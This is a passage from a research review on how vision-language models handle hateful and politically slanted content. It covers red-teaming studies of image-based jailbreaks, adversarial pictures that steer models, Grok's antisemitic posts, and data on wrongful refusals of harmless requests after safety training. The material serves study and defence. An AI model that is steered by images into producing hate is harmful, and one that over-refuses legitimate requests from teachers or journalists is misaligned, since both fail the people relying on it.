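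Wei and colleagues make a strong case for their account when the text is harmful, but the models could have recognised that harm from the words alone. Zou and colleagues mostly studied harm that came through the picture, so each account may be right about its own prompts. The three distinct groups show that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Harm that depends on both the picture and the text is a better test of whether a model connects the two. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, made 60 pairs of pictures that differed only in one small region, such as the colour of a traffic light. Three models judged whether a request like "Can I cross now?" was safe with each picture. In 78 cases, a model wrongly judged the request safe, but in 61 of those it correctly answered a direct question about the dangerous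 detail. The pattern was similar for two newer models, Gemma 4 (25 of 32) and Muse Glimmer (22 of 24).

The researchers traced where the information was lost. In correct judgements, it passed from the changed part of the picture to the words after the picture, and then to the last token. When a model saw a hazard but missed its significance, the vectors for those words moved only 9–20% as far towards "unsafe" as they did in correct judgements. When the question was about the detail itself, they moved 75–85% as far as normal. Making the words draw more heavily on the relevant image patches corrected 32 of 59 such errors, while no alternative method corrected more than 18.

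A question such as "Is the traffic light red?" also directs the model to the relevant detail, so 61 of 78 probably overstates how much the models notice unprompted. The experiment tested yes-or-no judgements about everyday dangers, not refusals to write hate speech.

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models' actual answers to harmful videos. Six models gave harmful answers 35.8% of the time when the accompanying text was openly harmful, and 48.3% when it was an innocent-sounding question on the same topic. With the innocent-sounding question, their refusal rate fell from 53.1% to 14.2%. Yet their accuracy on set questions about the videos' content was between 81% and 96%. In all six, the internal signal for refusal was weaker for a harmful video with innocent text than for harmful text without a video. The main problem is clearly not that the models fail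 to see what the videos show, although a model can describe a scene correctly without classifying it as harmful.

### Any picture or a harmful one?

The explanations make different predictions about a harmful text request with a blank picture.

| Explanation | Does a blank picture lead to more harmful answers? |
|---|---|
| Visual tuning wore away safety training | No, the text-only answers are already less safe |
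| Safety training used mostly text | Possibly, if any picture makes the prompt unfamiliar |
| Pictures shift the internal state towards apparent safety | Yes |
| The model fails to connect the picture's harm with the request | No, because the picture contains no harm |

LLaVA's results are consistent with a shift that any picture can cause. A picture's content can add to this shift. Wei and colleagues found larger shifts and more harmful answers when the harmful scene was clearer or the picture matched the text more closely. Content seems to matter more for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model refused 91% of openly harmful requests both without a picture and with a safe photograph, 85% with a blank picture and 77% with a harmful one.

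But pictures don't always weaken refusals. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tested 22 settings, counting some models twice, with reasoning on and off. A blank picture clearly made models less likely to refuse in seven settings and more likely in ten, so a shift towards apparent safety can't be a general rule. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused far fewer harmful requests with a blank picture, but a version with extra safety training on pictures refused more (95.4%, up from 87.2%). The direction of the effect may therefore depend more on a model's training than on its design.

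The picture seems to affect the decision to refuse. In the less cautious LLaVA, blocking later tokens from using the blank picture raised refusals of harmful requests from 29% to 55%, compared with 61% for text alone. Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter with a picture. When the researchers added the picture's average effect on the last-token vector to 100 harmless text-only requests, refusals rose from 44 to 65. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

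Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text, which *A Blank Image* disputes. The choice of requests probably explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues selected requests that models already refused reliably as text, which left less room for a picture to change the outcome. *A Blank Image* also used harmless requests that sound risky, and Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on those rose from 40% to 74%. Pictures may matter most when a model could either refuse or comply, as it might with a caption that only hints at contempt for a religious group.

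### Why a weaker refusal doesn't explain slant

Weakened refusal can't explain much political slant, because models seldom refuse to write slanted text in the first place. For example, a model would not normally refuse to say what is happening in a photo taken outside a town hall. If its caption describes "furious marchers", the slant must have a cause other than a failed refusal.

A more likely cause is that the model follows cues in its context. Language models learn to write text that fits what came before, and "furious" fits a tight crop of a shouting man better than a wide view of families behind a banner. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that answers to plain questions about a picture took the same route through the model as safety judgements but depended on a different direction. A picture could therefore influence a caption's wording without affecting refusal. This is an inference,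 since none of these studies of models' internal states measured political slant. Visual tuning might also weaken training in political balance, as it can weaken refusal training, but that is equally untested.

Both processes probably matter for hate speech. A hateful meme can supply the target and the stereotype, and a model that has become less likely to refuse can then use them in its response.

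Researchers could separate the two by giving a model the cropped and wide photographs with the same neutral question, then repeating the test with the refusal direction removed. If captions for the cropped photograph were still more slanted than those for the wide one, and by the same margin, weakened refusal would be an unlikely cause.

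## Commercial models and public incidents

Most experiments on hate speech and weakened refusals have used small open models, which anyone can download and run without extra protection. Commercial products usually add a system prompt (hidden instructions from the developer) and filters that check requests and answers, and their models are often stronger. A picture that stops LLaVA from refusing harmful requests might therefore have very little effect on ChatGPT or Claude.

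### The same requests with and without pictures

Working for the data company Appen, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) tested four commercial models in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. They hired 26 experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) to write 363 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair used a picture, and the other tried the same tactic in text alone. The prompts were requests for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Seventeen people then rated the 2,904 answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had produced each answer or whether the prompt included a picture.

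The prompts with pictures were slightly less successful on average, at 31% compared with 35% for text. The same team later sent the identical prompts to a successor of each model and had 12 people rate the answers.

| Developer | Older model | With picture | Text only | Newer model | With picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
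| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Among the older models, only Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable to pictures than to text. In the second round, the success rates for pictures and text were within two points of each other on every model except Pixtral Large, which was still more vulnerable to text. The biggest change was in OpenAI's models, where the success rate with pictures more than tripled.

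GPT-4o's good result with pictures seems to have come from frequent refusals. The team estimated that it gave a stock refusal to 83% of prompts with pictures but only 40% of text prompts. GPT-5 hardly ever gave one in either format, so GPT-4o's much higher refusal rate for pictures did not carry over to it. These estimates need some caution because the team credits Claude's low scores to frequent refusals, but its own counts show GPT-4o refusing about five times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5.

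### A higher success rate with fewer serious harms

GPT-5 looks less safe than GPT-4o in the table, but this ranking depends on how a successful attack is defined. Ford and colleagues describe the attack success rate as a share of prompts, but the published figures match the share of individual ratings above 1. Any rating above that threshold counts as a success, so mild and extreme harm count equally.

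Across both formats, raters called GPT-5's answers mildly harmful 14% of the time, up from 4% for GPT-4o. The share of ratings at the two most serious levels fell from 9.4% for GPT-4o to 5.5% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore had a higher attack success rate, although its answers were less often seriously harmful. A refusal that includes reasons and background gives raters more to object to than one that only apologises.

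Claude's increase was also mostly in mild harm, which rose from 5% to 11% of ratings, while the two most serious levels rose from 3.2% to 4.5%. Some of these changes may come from the raters, since the second group was smaller and could have been stricter about borderline answers.

The severity ratings also don't show that pictures made the older models more dangerous. In the first round, 16% of ratings for prompts with pictures were at the two most serious levels, compared with 19% for text.

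### What the pairs can show about hate

In 211 of the 363 prompts with pictures, the typed text was harmful and the picture was harmless. Another 89 had harmful text inside the picture. The remaining 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. A hateful meme with an innocent request for a slogan would belong to this last group. The averages therefore mostly measure whether attaching a harmless picture helps someone who is already asking for something harmful. It didn't help with most of these products, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that an unrelated picture gave attackers no advantage on GPT-4o.

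The text versions also sometimes contained information that the picture versions left for the model to work out. In one pair, where a user wants to find a pop star's home, the text version names the star, while the picture version relies on the model to recognise a photograph. A model that can't identify the person, or has been trained not to, will look safer with the picture for a reason unrelated to how it judges harm.

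Neither round has a separate category for hate speech. It could appear under unethical behaviour, since the red teamers' guidelines included an example based on a racist children's book, but the results don't report it separately. Political slant is grouped with disinformation. One prompt in that category included a meme supporting Donald Trump and asked for a longer version to persuade a friend. Many people would consider that ordinary campaigning, even if the meme exaggerates. Raters could rate the answer harmful because it makes false claims or just because they object to one-sided persuasion.

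The pairs are good evidence that pictures don't always make commercial models easier to attack, but much weaker evidence about hateful memes or slanted photographs. MLCommons' trial doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it used open models and had no category for hate.

### Developers' own tests

Testing a model through its developer interface can give a very different result from testing the app. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.7% of the responses were harmless. When the same model had a near-final version of the Claude app's system prompt, 99.5% were harmless, so the share that helped with the requested harm fell from 5.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic switched off its additional production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, for both tests.

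Appen's team used developer interfaces, so its results may overstate how well the same prompts would work in a consumer app, where a system prompt adds protection. But many businesses build products on those interfaces, and their customers don't automatically get that protection.

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate was almost two points lower than the previous release's, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The decline is therefore little reason to suspect a new weakness on hate speech, but an overall rate can't rule one out, and it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a picture.

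Tests of longer conversations, in which another Claude model played a user who gradually steered towards harm, gave a more relevant warning. Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, did worse than Mythos 5 on violent extremism. Reviewers found it slightly more willing to speak as an extremist after the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. A picture might supply the same excuse. For example, a photograph of a museum display could make a request for extremist slogans look like schoolwork. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues found that the most effective pictures were documents that appeared to authorise a request.

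Anthropic also tested political manipulation in 16 scenarios, with ten conversations for each. The simulated users asked for things like networks of fictitious citizens or a government's narrative adapted for a new audience, and gradually revealed their deceptive aims. In one case, Mythos 5.1 helped write messages for a social media campaign but declined to produce the posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look like independent voices. The model refused to help with the deception but accepted the partisan content. This is a sensible limit for a writing assistant, but a model that follows it can do well on a test of influence operations and still write messages as slanted as the user likes.

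These results are from the previous release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, lists vision among the improvements. Better vision could help a model notice a hate symbol in the corner of a photograph, but it could also make the model less safe by letting it read harmful images it would otherwise misread.

### How chatbots respond to antisemitic material

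The Anti-Defamation League instead tested how models treat ordinary users. For *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. Interpreting images was one of five tasks, along with survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations and document summaries. They scored how well the models detected and countered antisemitic and extremist claims.

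Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives overall scores out of 100: 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. The news aggregator also reports that Grok failed almost completely at image analysis. This could mean that Grok didn't detect the hostility in a picture, which is a different problem from writing something hateful in response to it.

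On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some summaries supplied arguments for a hateful theory without any counterargument or any sign that the theory was harmful. Models might show the same weakness when captioning a photograph of a hateful placard, because that task also requires them to convey hostile material supplied by the user without endorsing it.

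The five tasks can't show that a picture makes the problem worse, because they differed in more than format. A survey question calls for agreement or disagreement with a claim, while a request for a summary does much less to prompt disagreement. A fair comparison would present the same hateful claim as a typed sentence, in a document and on a placard, and use the same question each time.

The scores also combine hate speech with more contested political material. The models were generally better at rebutting old myths about Jewish control of the media than at rebutting claims the ADL classed as anti-Zionist or extremist. People disagree much more about when criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitism than about whether the old myths are antisemitic, so a low score on anti-Zionist material partly reflects where the ADL draws the line.

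### Grok's posts in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. The chatbot briefly called itself "MechaHitler", according to Digital Hate Review, a journal on online hate. The episode shows that a widely used commercial model can produce open hate speech in public, but the posts alone don't show whether an image can make a model do so.

When someone tags Grok under a post, its reply can depend on the post's text, any attached screenshot, earlier replies, the developer's instructions and the model's training. Even if a hateful exchange began with a screenshot, the screenshot may only have given Grok a subject. To test this, researchers would need the version of the model that wrote the replies. They would run the exchange with and without the screenshot, under both the instructions in force that day and an earlier, safer set.

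Suppose, using invented figures, that in such a test Grok wrote hateful replies 1% of the time with the safer instructions and no screenshot, 2% with the safer instructions and the screenshot, 10% with that day's instructions and no screenshot, and 40% with that day's instructions and the screenshot. The screenshot alone adds 1 percentage point and the instructions alone add 9, so the rate would reach only 11% if the two effects simply added up. The other 29 points appear only when the two are combined, so it would be misleading to blame either one for the whole rise. Changing the instructions would still be the obvious fix, since a company can't control which screenshots people post.

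Outsiders can't easily run this experiment, because they don't control Grok's instructions on X and the company can replace the model at any time. The altered headline from Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues is better evidence that a picture can steer what Grok posts, but it led Grok to make a mistaken identification, not to post abuse.

In the same issue of Digital Hate Review, Makhortykh and Kuznetsova (2026) argue that viral cases like this distract researchers from routine distortion. They write about misrepresentation of the Holocaust, but their argument also applies to captions. The problem is obvious when a chatbot names itself after Hitler. A model that regularly describes one side's marchers as a mob is much less likely to make the news, and each reader may see only one such caption.

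### Hateful material that people asked for

Most public evidence about AI and hate concerns material that users deliberately requested. The Anti-Defamation League tested four video generators, including Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, with 50 text prompts. According to Ynetnews' *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*, they produced antisemitic or extremist videos in at least 40% of the tests. This is a serious failure of the filters, but it provides no evidence about adversarial images because the prompts were text.

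The same is true of much of what reaches social media. *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, traces how one phrase mocking Jewish claims to the land of Israel spread. The phrase first circulated in comments. From July 2025, users turned it into videos with Veo 3, and people then posted the videos in comment sections to mock victims of antisemitic attacks. Veo 3 gave the message a new form and probably a larger audience, but users had the message in mind before they generated the videos.

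Some hateful posts may still have started with an adversarial image. Viewers can rarely tell from a finished video whether its maker typed one sentence, uploaded a meme or tried many disguised prompts before one worked. To estimate the share of posts that depended on an image, researchers would need the prompts, which AI companies have but outside monitors generally don't.

### How far it spreads

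CyberWell verified 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X from January 2025 to February 2026. All but 1.6% dated from June 2025 or later. Together they had 30.3 million views, an average of nearly 100,000 per post, and more than 2.8 million likes, comments and shares. The view counts for Facebook and Instagram cover only videos.

A single Instagram user, who made fake news segments, accounted for 5.5% of the posts but 18.6% of the views. That is about 17 posts averaging roughly 330,000 views each, compared with 85,000 for the other posts. A few skilled or popular accounts may therefore affect reach more than the number of people who can get a generator to produce a hateful video.

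Posts that called for, justified or glorified violence against Jews made up 33% of the set. They attracted 34% of the views, about the same as their share of posts, but 41% of the likes, comments and shares. CyberWell sees this as a sign that the platforms' algorithms amplified them. A simpler explanation would also fit the figures, that people who already follow such accounts are keen to like what they post. Measuring what AI adds would require comparing these posts with similar handmade ones from the same accounts.

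CyberWell's set is clearly a small part of the total. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Rabbis Spread Antisemitism on TikTok* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes 49 coordinated accounts with over 950,000 followers and 10 million likes, almost four times as many likes as all of CyberWell's posts received. The accounts' followers may overlap, and some of the liked videos may not have been hateful, but even a fraction of those likes would be substantial.

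These accounts also used AI to make their speakers seem authoritative. An antisemitic stereotype may be more convincing from someone who appears to be a rabbi than from an anonymous stranger. Text filters would miss that part of the harm because the words would be the same whoever appeared to speak them.

### What the platforms removed

The platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts that CyberWell collected. The rate was 88% on TikTok, 67% on Meta's platforms, 28% on YouTube and 20% on X. The figure for X comes from only about 25 posts, so it is very rough.

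The overall removal rate was higher than the 52.5% that CyberWell found for antisemitic posts of all kinds in 2025. The mix of platforms can account for the whole difference, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that platforms deal with AI-generated hate more effectively. X made up 8% of the AI-generated posts but 37% of the earlier set. If X had made up 37% of the AI-generated posts, with the same removal rates, the overall rate would have been about 50%. CyberWell also gives the mix as a likely reason, along with the larger share of violent posts, which platforms remove more strictly.

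Removal rates also depend on who reports the posts. CyberWell is a trusted flagger for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, so it reports posts to them through a recognised channel. The platforms might have removed fewer of these posts if only ordinary users had reported them. They took down 87% of the posts that explicitly promoted violence, but posts of this kind often collected hundreds of thousands of views before removal.

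Most of the posts that stayed online were implied hate, which relied on coded phrases, mockery of the Holocaust, stereotypes about greed, or labels such as "satire". People who want their posts to stay up therefore have a reason to make them look milder, as hostile jokes and meme-based slogans already do.

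## Defences and their cost to legitimate speech

A company that offers a vision-language model can try to stop hateful output by cleaning uploaded pictures, training the model to refuse harmful combinations of pictures and text, making it reason about what a combination means before it answers, or having a second model check requests and answers. Every method except cleaning pictures can also make the model refuse a history teacher who wants to discuss a propaganda poster.

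| Defence | Hateful content people can see | Harmless parts that combine | Altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the picture | No | No | Often |
| Safety training on pictures and text | Yes | Sometimes | Uncertain |
| Reasoning before answering | Sometimes | Sometimes | Uncertain |
| Checking with a second model | Yes | Sometimes | If the answer is openly hateful |

Unlike the other defences, the second model can check the caption itself, so it doesn't matter how the picture led to a hateful one. Captions that are only slanted mostly get past all four defences.

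### Cleaning the picture

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested a cleaning method called DiffPure on the pictures they had built to make MiniGPT-4 write hateful text. DiffPure adds random noise to drown out the adversarial perturbation, then uses an image generator to reconstruct a clean picture. When the model was given an unaltered picture of a panda, Perspective classified 34.8% of its continuations of unfinished sentences as toxic in some way. The four adversarial pictures raised this rate to between 54% and 67%. Cleaning at the middle of three noise levels brought it to within 3 percentage points of 34.8% for all four. The other two levels also worked in most cases, but left three results near 50%. The rate of identity attacks fell from as much as 17.4% to 4% or less at every noise level.

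None of these pictures came from an attacker who designed the perturbation to survive the cleaning. Qi and colleagues warned that such an attack might succeed. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also skip the cleaning. The cleaning is therefore most useful for protecting users from pictures that someone else has altered.

Cleaning can't remove the hateful message from a meme, because the reconstruction is supposed to preserve what people can see. It could still alter small details. If a generator redraws the town-hall photograph, it could change the lettering on a distant placard, which would be a problem for a journalist checking whether the picture is genuine.

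### Safety training and wrongful refusals

*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of safety training on two open models that reason before they answer. It reports how often jailbreaks succeeded and how often the models refused harmless requests with sensitive-looking content.

| Training | LLaVA-CoT: successful attacks | LLaVA-CoT: wrongful refusals | R1-OneVision: successful attacks | R1-OneVision: wrongful refusals |
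|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.1% | 30.7% | 60.3% | 33.4% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% | 0.2% | 85.2% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-guided | 1.7% | 55.9% | 2.6% | 58.7% |

All four methods worked well against the attacks but greatly increased wrongful refusals. After VLGuard training, LLaVA-CoT resisted nearly every attack but refused more than nine in ten of the harmless requests. Its average score on general questions about pictures fell only from 61.5% to 60.3%, so a developer who looked only at ordinary ability tests would think the training had done almost no harm.

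Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align train a model on explanations written by a stronger model, which has its own threshold for refusing. In Yousaf and colleagues' self-guided method, the model writes its own training examples. It drafts reasoning about a harmful request, revises the draft with guidance about the harm, and then writes a final answer with separate guidance about what to decide. For safe requests, it trains on its own unguided answers. In a test on LLaVA-CoT, adding the guidance on the final answer cut the attack success rate from 29.9% to 1.7%, while wrongful refusals on one set of requests rose only from 53.6% to 57.5%.

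Even this method made models refuse more harmless requests, which the averages partly obscure. On MOSSBench, one of the two sets of harmless requests, R1-OneVision refused 3.3% before the self-guided training and 48.3% afterwards. Both sets consist of requests chosen because they tend to trigger refusals, so the model wouldn't refuse half of everyday requests. But teachers and journalists who work with hateful pictures send more requests of this kind than most people do.

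Developers also need to measure how often models wrongly refuse requests that come with pictures. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* compared LLaVA-1.5 with and without VLGuard's safety training. The safety-trained version's refusal rate on harmless requests was about 36 percentage points higher when the requests were plain text, and 67 points higher when a blank picture was attached. A text-only test would therefore have shown only about half of the difference found with the picture.

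Some defences train models without teaching them to refuse. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) taught models which instruction to follow when an image and text give conflicting instructions. The training included no safety data, yet the models became more resistant to attacks that put harmful requests in images. This approach could help against attacks that hide an instruction in an image, but it is less likely to help with a meme that contains a stereotype and no instruction.

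*Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025) uses the attackers' technique as a defence, adding a specially computed picture to the prompt to reduce both harmful answers and wrongful refusals. It reports far fewer wrongful refusals on MOSSBench, but the researchers used a fifth of that benchmark to compute the picture, so the benefit may be smaller on unfamiliar requests.

### Reasoning about the combined meaning

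*ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reasoning helps models judge whether a harmless sentence and a harmless photograph combine into an insult. When GPT-4o had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, its accuracy on such implied toxicity rose from 70.2% to 73.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 73.9% to 77.5%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the models gave the verdict first and explained it afterwards. Reasoning made a smaller difference on openly toxic material, where there is less to work out.

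A model can also reason correctly and still refuse. Yousaf and colleagues showed a model trained with Think-in-Safety a photograph of a basketball game and asked whether the sentence "Shoot!!" was safe. The model recognised that the picture suggested sport but refused because the word could have a violent meaning. More reasoning wouldn't have helped, because the model had already interpreted the picture correctly. It had learned to refuse anything ambiguous.

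Long reasoning also slows down safety checks. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety checker that can answer at once or go through its rules one by one. The quick mode took 0.43 seconds per item, while the slow mode took 7.28 seconds and scored less than one point higher on tests with pictures and text. A mixed mode, which reasons only when the quick verdict is uncertain, achieved nearly all of that gain in 0.67 seconds.

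### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes several, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, which checks text and pictures together. A company can replace a guard model without retraining its main model.

Cui and colleagues built ShieldVLM to detect harm that arises only when an image and text combine. They collected 2,100 such items, most of them made with help from GPT-4o and an image generator. The items are divided equally among seven categories. One covers discrimination and stereotypes, and another covers offensive content, including hate speech and religious disrespect, but none covers political slant.

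Half the test items were harmless, so guessing would score 50%. On posts that combined a picture with a statement, OpenAI's moderation service scored 50.1% because it flagged almost nothing. GPT-4o scored 74.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.1% and ShieldVLM 89.1%. The published scores imply that ShieldVLM missed about 19% of the harmful posts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o wrongly flagged a similar share of harmless posts but missed nearly half of the harmful ones.

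ShieldVLM had an advantage because it had trained on items from the same collection. Most of the harmful pictures in its training data were computer-generated, while the harmless posts used everyday photographs from a standard collection, so the model could partly have learned to tell the sources apart. Cui and colleagues suspect that it picked up some superficial patterns. The 3% false alarm rate is a poor guide to how ShieldVLM would treat a museum photograph of a Nazi poster, which is much harder to judge than an everyday scene.

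*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 guard and general models as safety checkers. The table shows how often six of them caught prompts whose picture and text were each safe alone but harmful together, and how often they wrongly flagged two kinds of harmless prompt: harmless pictures paired with instructions worded like known attacks, and ordinary questions about pictures.

| Model | Harmful combinations caught | Attack-like harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary questions flagged |
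|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 37% | 25% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, trained as a guard | 49% | 47% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 25% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 37% | 2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 74% | 21% |

OmniGuard rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed almost all of the harmful combinations. GuardReasoner-Omni caught the most, but it flagged harmless prompts that resembled attacks just as often, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it understood the combinations. Guard training helped Qwen3-Omni catch more harmful combinations but nearly doubled its false alarms on the attack-like harmless prompts. Much of what it learned was evidently about the wording of the text, because it flagged 49% of prompts after the researchers replaced harmful pictures with blank ones, up from 19% before the training.

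Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, showed that attackers can also make guard models block safe content.

### Why a few false alarms matter

Even a low rate of false alarms can block more legitimate requests than hateful ones, because most people aren't asking for hate speech. If *h* is the share of requests that are hateful, *r* the share of those that the guard catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then

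$$\text{share of blocked requests that are hateful} = \frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 1% are hateful, and a guard catches 90% of those but also wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate requests. It blocks 900 hateful requests and 2,970 legitimate ones, so only 23% of the blocked requests are hateful. That percentage falls further as hateful requests become rarer.

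The false alarms also affect some users more than others. A teacher preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda, a reporter captioning a photo of an extremist rally and someone asking what an antisemitic meme means all have to show the model hateful material. Chowdhury and colleagues note that meme classifiers can react to a sensitive word whatever its context. A guard that did the same would be most likely to block users like these, who have good reasons to ask.

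Benchmarks have only begun to cover these users. *CSR-Bench* (2026) has 296 harmless image-text pairs that look dangerous, including educational questions about sensitive historical events. It also checks whether the model's answer is useful, since a vague reply about a poster is little better than a refusal. Gemini 1.5 would probably have done badly on it under a cautious instruction, because it refused 62% of VLSU's borderline prompts.

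A company could write exemptions for these users. SingGuard reads its rules each time it checks something, so a school could allow hate symbols in history lessons without retraining the model. Bai and colleagues tested this by changing the rules while keeping the content the same. When a new rule banned something previously allowed, SingGuard's slow mode was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B. When a new rule allowed something previously banned, SingGuard was right 72.2% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 73.8%. SingGuard's training had improved how it enforced new bans but not how it handled exemptions. At that rate, it would still block more than a quarter of the material the school meant to allow.

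### Rewriting a hateful meme

A model can also try to remove the hate from a meme instead of refusing to process it. Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4o decide whether the hate came from the words, the picture, or the two together. It then wrote new words or chose a replacement picture from a set of harmless ones.

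The researchers produced 631 new versions of 490 hateful memes and had at least three people judge each one. The judges found 88.4% of the new versions non-hateful, and 68.8% both non-hateful and coherent. When the researchers skipped the diagnosis and replaced the words or the picture at random, only 41.8% met both criteria. Memes whose words were hateful on their own were easier to fix (93.6% became non-hateful) than memes that were hateful only when the words and picture were combined (82.3%).

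The judges didn't rate whether a new version kept the meme's original point, and many versions couldn't have. If the point of a meme is contempt for a religious group, removing the contempt changes the message. Rewriting makes sense as a suggestion to someone who didn't realise that a joke was hateful. It doesn't help a moderator who needs to understand the original, and a platform that rewrote people's memes without asking would be attributing to them things they didn't say.

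### Why a stricter hate filter won't catch slant

A company could not catch slanted captions by lowering its hate filter's threshold, because slant is not a weak form of hate speech. The caption that calls bypass protesters a mob, for example, attacks no protected group.

In an invented example, a filter scores a hateful caption at 0.95, a victim's account of the abuse they received at 0.70, a teacher's question about a swastika at 0.50 and the mob caption at 0.10. A threshold of 0.80 would stop only the hateful caption. To catch the mob caption, the company would have to lower the threshold to 0.10, which would also block the victim's account and the teacher's question. This order is plausible because hate filters respond to slurs, symbols and the names of targeted groups, none of which appear in a polite endorsement of one party.

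Filters built for political material can be inaccurate. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests, four of the best-performing models averaged 90% accuracy on topics such as illegal activity and fraud but only 55% on other sensitive topics, including ethics and politics. The detector for propagandistic memes in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* reached an F1 score of 0.61, averaged over the categories, which is too unreliable for deciding what people may say about an election.

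More accurate filters would still often miss slant, because they check one caption at a time. When a caption is accurate, people can often detect its slant only by comparing it with the caption for a closely matched photograph. Campaigners are also entitled to ask for one-sided captions, and blocking these would limit legitimate speech without protecting anyone from hate.

Paired prompts are better suited to detecting political slant. A developer could compare a model's captions for matched photographs of opposing protests and adjust the model if it treats one side more harshly. This happens before release, so it doesn't block anyone's request. The developer would also need to grade each caption separately to catch hostility aimed equally at both sides.

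Disclosure could help once people are using the model. When a user asks for a partisan caption, the model could write it and label it as one side's view. When a user asks only what is happening in a photograph, the model could separate what it can see from what it infers, for instance by saying that a man is shouting but the picture doesn't show why. However, people can remove the label before they post the caption, and a model steered by altered pixels might omit it or describe its slanted answer as neutral.

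### How strict the limits should be

Supporters of stricter limits can point out that refusing a legitimate request often does less harm than producing hateful content. A teacher whose question is refused can rephrase it or open a textbook, while the people attacked in a hateful video can't undo its spread. Platforms often remove such material late, as CyberWell found with violent posts that had already collected hundreds of thousands of views. Stopping it at the model would be faster. The argument is strongest for systems that post in public, where a single bad answer can reach many people.

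One argument for fewer limits is that a determined propagandist can switch to an open model and remove its safeguards, while a museum or a newspaper will probably stay with the commercial product and put up with its refusals. Political limits are also risky because somebody has to decide which opinions are too sensitive. SingGuard's default rules include a category for politically sensitive content, which an operator under government pressure could define broadly. The nine mostly Chinese models in Yang and colleagues' study refused a quarter of text requests to introduce politically sensitive subjects.

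The disagreement depends partly on facts that nobody has measured well. Strict limits prevent real harm if most people who want hateful captions would give up after a refusal, but they mainly burden everyone else if those people would switch to another model.

Limits that depend on the task would meet many of the objections on both sides. A model can explain an antisemitic poster to a pupil without writing a new one, so a company can freely allow description, translation and historical context while tightly restricting the creation or posting of new attacks. It can also allow partisan captions, provided they don't make false claims or impersonate anyone. These limits would still block some legitimate work. People who train moderators, for example, may need new examples of hateful memes, and their requests can look exactly like a propagandist's. A company could give verified organisations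 supervised access, but this would leave out independent researchers and small community groups that can't easily prove who they are.
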